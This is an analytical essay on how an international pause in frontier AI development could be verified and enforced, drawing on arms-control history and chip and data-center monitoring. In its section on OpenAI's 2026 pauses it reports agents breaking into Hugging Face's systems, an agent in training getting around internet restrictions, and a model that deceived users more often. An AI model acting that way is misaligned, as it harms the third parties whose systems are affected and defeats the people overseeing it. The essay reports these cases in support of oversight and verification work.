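Deterring a violation is much easier than making sure that it fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each of two countries, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But as Gan points out, a government that cheats anyway, out of misjudgement or recklessness, would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formulas, cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring,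 which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the exact numbers mean little, but deterring a violation would remain easier than preventing one under many other assumptions.

### When the alarm may be false

Gan's inspectors never accuse anyone wrongly, but real inspectors would. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service.

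False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest country faces a chance $a$ of a false accusation, and pays the same penalty as a guilty one, the condition becomes

$$p \ge \frac{g + aL}{g+L}.$$

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, a 10 percent chance of a false accusation raises the required chance of detection from 25 to 32.5 percent.

Cartels face the same problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit production but cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member cheats but also when customers buy less. The firms start a price war whenever the price drops below a set level, and they return to cooperation after a fixed time. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms, and all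 of them know it. They still have to fight it, because if they excused low prices as bad luck, any member could cheat without being punished.

In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti found that the best scheme of this kind needs only two modes, cooperation and punishment. Firms decide whether to switch between them based on the latest price.

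A temporary punishment can preserve most of an agreement's value. Suppose two countries review the evidence every quarter, and 5 percent of reviews produce a false alarm. If any alarm ends the agreement for good, the agreement will last about five years on average. If an alarm only suspends it for two quarters, the agreement will be in force for about 20 of every 22 quarters. The suspension has to hurt enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but any further punishment is wasteful because honest countries suffer it too.

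A cartel can punish cheating with a price war and then go back to the old price. Suspending a halt on AI development is a poor punishment, however, because countries that resume work for six months cannot unlearn what they discover. Delayed chip deliveries or a temporary loss of market access would be easier to reverse.

### Small steps that invite a response

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile powers to begin cooperating without an agreement, which became known as graduated reciprocation. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the other side to respond in kind. It keeps making small concessions for a while even if the other side doesn't respond. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the other side takes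 advantage, the first side responds in proportion. No single step should leave a country unable to defend itself.

Taking small steps in turn can work without inspectors if each side can see the other's steps for itself. This approach suited a moratorium on nuclear tests because distant instruments could detect a test. It also needs a rival that wants less tension, although small steps are a low-risk way to find out whether the rival does.

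Some steps in AI meet the first condition because a rival can observe them, such as opening a data center to foreign visitors or letting a rival government test a model before release. A rival cannot observe a company postponing a training run. When Anthropic postponed one in 2026, its competitors and the Chinese government had little evidence of this beyond the company's word. Osgood's method is therefore better suited in its early rounds to increasing openness than to stopping research.

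### What else inspectors would see

States often refuse more openness, even though it should make their promises easier to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

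In this model, deals fail because inspectors learn more than whether a country is arming. If inspections revealed only that, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the parties could agree on better inspections.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. Its government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The world was therefore never sure the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

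The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work, or located near other secrets. AI research fits this description very closely. The code and training records that would prove compliance are also what a competitor would most like to copy. An inspector who counts warheads, by contrast, learns little about how to build one. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

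Choussat and Khoja (2026) reply in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs, companies discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. On this view, letting Chinese and American inspectors into each other's AI companies would give away little that spies could not already get. This may be true of trade secrets, but it is less reassuring where a company also works for the military, because a government may then fear for its survival, as Iraq's did.

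Coe and Vaynman's model also supports starting with a loose limit. Secretly building one more nuclear weapon gains a state little if it is allowed 100 but a great deal if it is allowed none, so a complete ban needs closer monitoring. By the same logic, countries could accept a generous compute cap with modest checks but would need more intrusive checks as the cap fell.

### Sanctions, chip denial and sabotage

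No outside authority can fine a state for breaking its promise the way a court can fine a company. States therefore generally enforce arms control by reciprocity, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, so a violator can expect others to start developing the weapon too. In AI, this threat is weak against a country that thinks it can win the race before others catch up, and carrying it out would bring back the danger the halt was supposed to prevent.

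Sanctions can raise $L$ without restarting the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes that a coalition ban imports of AI services from countries that refuse to join, and give members access to the coalition's supervised computers. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions.

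Withholding chips also reduces $g$, because a violator with fewer chips takes longer to reach the prize and may never get there. This is unusually practical because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect its rivals to disrupt the project before it succeeded. They would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centers. A state could trigger this response by, for example, running a large fleet of AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement.

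Arnold's main objection is that rivals see too little of each other's work. They might attack a harmless data center, or miss an algorithmic breakthrough that leaves no trace in chip purchases. American policymakers said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, even though it came from a known company.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the trigger for sabotage is hard to define, because AI takes over research gradually and a state can always go a little further without clearly crossing a line. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, since a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent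 of those it could have reached.

Another objection concerns $L$. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that a state loses its programme whether it halts the project or rivals sabotage it. If a violator loses only the forbidden project to sabotage, $L$ is little more than the money it has spent, and the required chance of detection approaches 100 percent. Rivals could raise $L$ by threatening other targets, but this would make war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a similar danger if AI projects become hard to hack, because missiles might then be the only credible threat left.

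Hendrycks and Khoja answer much of this. They say most projections give rivals months or years to respond once AI systems take over research. They argue vague triggers can still deter, noting that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. A state that has to protect its data centers against attack also has less to spend on research. They add that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone endorses the idea. This last point is persuasive and a good reason to agree in advance on how to avoid escalation, but it does not make sabotage a reliable way to enforce a halt.

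Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the fear that drives the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for more resilience, but without slowing American progress. If a country could withstand a rival's temporary lead, the rival would gain less from cheating, so a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

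### Does a pause give the lead to whoever cheats?

Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification toothless, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. If one side did stop, the result might be worse, because it would fall behind without knowing it and the lead would pass to whoever cared least about keeping promises, and perhaps least about safety. Even MIRI accepts part of this objection, agreeing that if only some countries join, the reckless ones will pull ahead of the cautious ones.

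A developer gains more by cheating when the others have given up more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's odds of winning the race. Under the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, a cheating developer would gain at most two or three months with each much stronger model. That advantage is real but probably not decisive, and the honest side could abandon the rule if it saw its rival pulling ahead. A total halt would expose the honest side to a far larger loss. But small restrictions also add little safety, and the advantage from breaking them accumulates if nobody notices for several generations of models.

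A leader can also give up part of its lead by pausing, and that lead may last longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues give an American pause. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader never reacts. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after it restarts. By then the follower has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace.

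These results depend on assumed catch-up times that Gan took from a scenario by Lifland's group. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The follower could also use a temporary lead to do harm, for example by launching a cyberattack. And if two developers are level, neither has a lead to give up.

A coalition that controls the supply of chips could restrain countries that refuse to join. MIRI thinks that no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. The chips outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Better algorithms could eventually reduce the number of chips they needed, but MIRI expects this to take many years for a country with little compute.

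Chip control offers much less protection against cheating by the United States or China, which would enter the agreement with large stocks of chips. MIRI would require a country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters, but a government preparing to break out would have little reason to cooperate. An unverified total halt therefore remains risky for these two countries. They have a stronger case for starting with limits that a cheat would gain little by breaking, and tightening them only as fast as each can better see what the other is doing.

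## What happened to earlier pauses that could not be verified

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. None of them had accepted inspections. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for one year from October 31 and to renew the suspension if the talks made progress. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs, on November 1 and 3. American instruments detected both, and Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but he continued the suspension.

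Nuclear tests in the open air were hard to hide because they scattered radioactive dust that aircraft could collect far away, but underground tests were harder to detect. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests that October produced weaker signals than expected. A US panel put the network's limit closer to 20 kilotons, and physicists calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion. Soviet delegates suspected that the Americans had revised the numbers to avoid a ban. The talks stalled over how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

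As far as anyone has established, all three countries then kept the promise for 34 months. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 shows none between November 1958 and September 1961, and it dates the first Soviet underground test to October 1961. If the list is right, the Soviet Union never carried out the secret tests that negotiators argued about for years. During the pause, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the United States carried out about 35 borderline experiments, in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of ordinary explosive. Eisenhower's government decided that these did not count as weapons tests, and Los Alamos did not publish an account of them until 1987.

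Eisenhower let the formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959 but promised to give notice before testing again. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded more than 50 devices in just over two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. A series of that size takes months to prepare, and the moratorium had not restricted preparation. The United States responded with a small underground test within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

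A halt on large training runs would have the same gap. A developer could use the halt to build data centers and collect data, then start a run on the day it left the agreement. Even if others noticed the run quickly, they might still be months behind.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning nuclear tests they could not verify. In the final negotiations over inspections, the Soviet side had offered two or three a year and the Americans had asked for seven. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspections because it prohibits only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each government could monitor by national technical means. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced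 radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. A cap on only the most visible kind of AI training would probably have similar results.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It allows research for protective and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on its owner's intent. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted the treaty on these terms. It had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because its officials saw little military use for such weapons.

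The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also developed medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The best clue outsiders had was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. Convincing evidence arrived only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The detection time (the time from the start of a violation until others have convincing evidence of it) was therefore about 14 years, even if the count starts only when the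 treaty took effect in 1975. When American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still admitted nothing.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention, and ordered it to stop. He also told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound on the likely day of the leak. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. In recent years the US State Department has again judged that Russia has an offensive programme.

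Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in December 1991. If his account is typical, the United States had kept its word for two decades without convincing the people who ran the Soviet program.

This case is relevant to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which assumes that states in an AI agreement could not shut down one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that expects to keep its violation secret risks little damage to its reputation. By 2001, negotiators had drafted a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. The United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman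 later described this trade-off.

Secret AI research would be as hard to tell from permitted work as secret biological research was. But the Soviet Union was a closed society, and its scientists could not leave for a rival or talk to a reporter. An American AI company could hardly keep a violation secret for 14 years. A Chinese state project might stay secret longer than an American one, but a developer with a large lead would be tempted to use what it had built, and others might notice.

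### The six-month pause and Anthropic's pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the key developers, but it did not explain how to verify one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading developer agreed to pause, so the episode can't show whether one would have kept its promise. In May Google said it was training its next model, Gemini, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked for a while, for its own reasons, but outsiders had only Altman's word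 for it.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of dangerous capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this applied to development as well as deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

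Outsiders could not see Anthropic's training runs, and the company itself often could not tell whether the condition for a pause had been met. Anthropic (2026) gave biological weapons as an example when explaining the later change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In May 2025 the company activated its stricter safeguards and carried on. It announced no pause under the policy.

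On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive asked in TIME what sense such commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic also expected the safeguards for more capable models to be much harder to provide, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". The earlier safeguards had cost a reasonable amount, so the company withdrew its promise before keeping it became expensive. It said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

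Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would wait until its own safeguards were as good. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Competitors don't show each other their unreleased models, so the promise depends on facts that a company may be unable to observe, and it could honestly conclude for years that neither condition had been met.

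Under the same version, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. By then it had revised the policy at least three more times, according to its own list of versions. Under the February terms, reaching this threshold did not by itself require a pause. The company's plans for it included stronger security, complete records of AI development and risk reports with outside review.

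### OpenAI's two pauses

The clearest example of an AI company stopping work came after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The main source is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume as it met new security rules. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When the paper was published on August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

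OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no start or end dates. Its newsletter *Pacing our model development* added that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. AI agents kept working. OpenAI (2026) reported elsewhere that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, whereas before June agent effort had been below human labour. The pause therefore covered an important stage of training during a summer when the use of AI for research grew very fast.

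OpenAI's safety policy had also committed it in advance to stop developing any model whose hacking ability reached a level it called "Critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On August 7, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached that level. Many kinds of work on Astra then stopped until they could meet stricter security requirements, but some training and testing continued under those requirements. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and said that day that it had built the model on its largest training run ever, using more than 100,000 chips (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The two announcements don't show whether that run was the one on hold in August or had ended long before.

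Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand unedited agent transcripts with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that they were there to study what the agents had done, mostly between July 7 and 13. They did not set out to check the pause, and OpenAI's planned fixes were outside their remit. OpenAI also announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model most involved in the attack, but OpenAI (2026) is again the only source for this.

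The company told the public that the new controls had delayed its research at great cost, that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that its largest run was on hold. An outright lie is unlikely because hundreds of employees would have known, but that doesn't help much with vaguer questions, such as how much of the staff and computing power moved to other research.

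A second, broader pause followed after an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20. The company stopped all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then testing its defences further. Since August, its rules had required staff to halt a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Although the company wanted to stop, it took longer than those rules allowed. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

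OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For three weeks, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. METR and Redwood had meanwhile found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a separate review. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

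A third decision was easier for customers to notice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reported that in late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and deceived users more often.

### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person lived. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone the same day, which was the only way it could comply, as Amir wrote for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's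 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, but any customer who tried to use the models could confirm that Anthropic had obeyed.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Aaj News, 2026) reported that the government first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

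The order shows that a government can get a company to withdraw a model within hours, but not that it could stop development as easily. The licence rule restricted access to two finished models. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's American researchers kept using them to build the next ones, or whether its foreign employees had lost access. Amir also notes that, according to Anthropic, the weakness that worried the government could already be reproduced in rival systems, which the order did not cover.

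### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out the 2023 letter, because no leading developer promised anything.

| Promise or order | Could outsiders see a breach? | When was it due to end? | What would a breach cost? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes in the open air, but underground only for larger tests | After a year, then renewed, then open-ended | Rivals would resume testing | All three kept it for 34 months, then the Soviet Union resumed openly |
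| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Never | Rivals would resume, and the public feared fallout | All three have kept the ban on open-air tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Rarely | Never | A complaint that the Soviet Union could veto | The Soviet Union broke it for its whole remaining existence |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | No | No date set | Criticism | Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months |
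| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | No | When OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards | Criticism | OpenAI ended one after two weeks and the other within 11 days |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes for customers' access | When the government lifted it | Legal penalties | Anthropic obeyed for 18 days |

Promises about observable acts did better. The longest-lasting success, the 1963 test ban treaty, covered tests that every major power could detect for itself, while the worst failure was a ban on activity that almost nobody could detect. But the 1963 treaty was also easy to keep because weapons designers could continue testing underground, and this may explain its survival as well as visibility does. Visibility reliably gave the other side prompt warning, but it did not stop a party that had decided to leave. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in full view in 1961, and the United States left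 the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while inspectors were reporting that Iran complied.

End dates seem to have mattered less. The test moratorium lasted 20 months past its expiry because neither side wanted to be the first to test. The 1963 treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both have unlimited duration, but they turned out very differently. Finke looked at eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the convention, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved before the whole treaty ended. OpenAI's September pause did have such a condition, but OpenAI alone decided when the condition was met. An end date might still make governments more willing to sign. These cases can't show whether it does, because they include only promises that somebody made.

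The consequences of breaking a promise mattered when they were quick and certain, as they were for Anthropic in June. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing even though it knew the Americans would follow. The burden of keeping a promise may explain more of what happened. The Soviet government resumed testing when it wanted new weapons and a show of strength over Berlin, and Anthropic rewrote its policy when the next safeguards looked too demanding for one company acting alone. Neither waited for a rival to break the rules. A staged restriction is most likely to fail at the step where it first becomes hard to keep, so drafters should require the best evidence of compliance at that step.

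Six cases are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Suppose three of the promises had been visible and three hidden, and only the visible ones had held. If visibility made no difference and exactly three of the six were bound to hold, that result would still occur by chance once in 20 times. The real cases are less neat, and they aren't independent, since the negotiators of 1963 were reacting to what happened in 1961. Some failures are also missing from the record. The size of the Soviet biological programme became known because people defected and the state collapsed. A violation that was never discovered would appear in the table as a promise kept.

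The biological programme shows that a project with tens of thousands of workers can stay secret for a long time. The test moratorium is strong evidence that rivals sometimes keep a promise without inspectors, though this evidence depends partly on Russia's own list of tests. Neither case is enough to estimate how likely a developer would be to cheat on an AI halt, or how soon others would find out.

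## Evidence that can be gathered from outside

How soon others would discover a broken halt depends partly on what they can learn without the developer's help. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, eight of which are for finding covert projects. In rough order of priority, these are whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known targets, intelligence gathering on unknown targets, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, public orders from leaders, lie detection and sting operations. Several of the last five need the suspected country's cooperation. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, because a violator needs only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves.

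### Buildings, heat and electricity

A very large data center is fairly easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the usual signs, such as a big pale-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. A hall of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Images taken over time also show when a data center was built. At two sites, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and one in the United Arab Emirates, the images did not match the companies' announcements.

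Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre, so analysts estimate the site's power use from its cooling equipment. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the research organisation Epoch AI counts and measures the fans, but its estimate of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A site that seems to draw 100 megawatts might draw anywhere from 50 to 200. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site could hold between 36,000 and 143,000 chips.

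Infrared images can show that a site is running, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, but they can't show what the chips are doing.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) analysed how the signs of a data center fade as the site gets smaller. They consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence is a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

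| Chips at the site | Power | Cooling equipment seen from above | Data centers worldwide that draw at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

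Four missed sites are weak evidence for a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold is based on this one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the threshold also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. They conclude that outsiders cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone is actively hiding them, although sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s take about a month to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP, the whole allowance at step 3 of the example ladder.

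Electricity records can help identify data centers because they draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A data center that draws only 0.1 megawatts looks like any of several million ordinary business customers. The utility must also hand over its records, which a government running a secret project would hardly allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking the companies that supply data centers, which need many specialised parts besides chips.

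### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centers, so the size of any single building matters less. The chip supply chain is also narrow. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If every new chip went to a monitored site, investigators would only need to find chips sold before the agreement began.

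The accounting itself is a subtraction:

$$\text{unaccounted} = \text{produced} - \text{declared} - \text{lost or destroyed}.$$

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using Epoch AI's data. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, a 1 percent error leaves 202,000 unaccounted for. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at full speed, so at 40 percent utilization these chips would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in

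$$\frac{10^{26}}{202{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.24 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 14 days. The training times that Scher and colleagues give imply a speed two and a half times as high, which would cut this to six days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the missing chips would draw about 283 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. In one place, then, the chips would be hard to miss. Spread over many sites they might not be, so verifiers need the count as well as the satellites.

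The current error is larger than 1 percent. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million chips untraced, or 5 percent of the total. Even known owners may not disclose where their chips are. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the stock to specific buildings, although it looked only for large ones.

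Smuggling explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these. A smuggled chip may not belong to a secret project, since ordinary Chinese start-ups want chips too, but a verifier who cannot find the chip cannot tell who is using it or for what.

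The other terms can also be wrong. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, so American verifiers would have to trust Chinese production figures or get into the factories. Owners can easily overstate losses. If owners worldwide reported that 3 percent of their chips had failed when only 2 percent had, 202,000 working chips would be missing from the count. Verifiers could prevent this by counting a chip as destroyed only after they had seen the remains.

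Lifland's group assumes in Plan A that governments could track chips much better than they do today. In the procedure summarised in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first, and within a year the count extends to every company with more than about 2,800. Analysts can't trace about 1 percent of sales. Satellites later find half of that, and governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says governments could track down 98.5 percent of chips.

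A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

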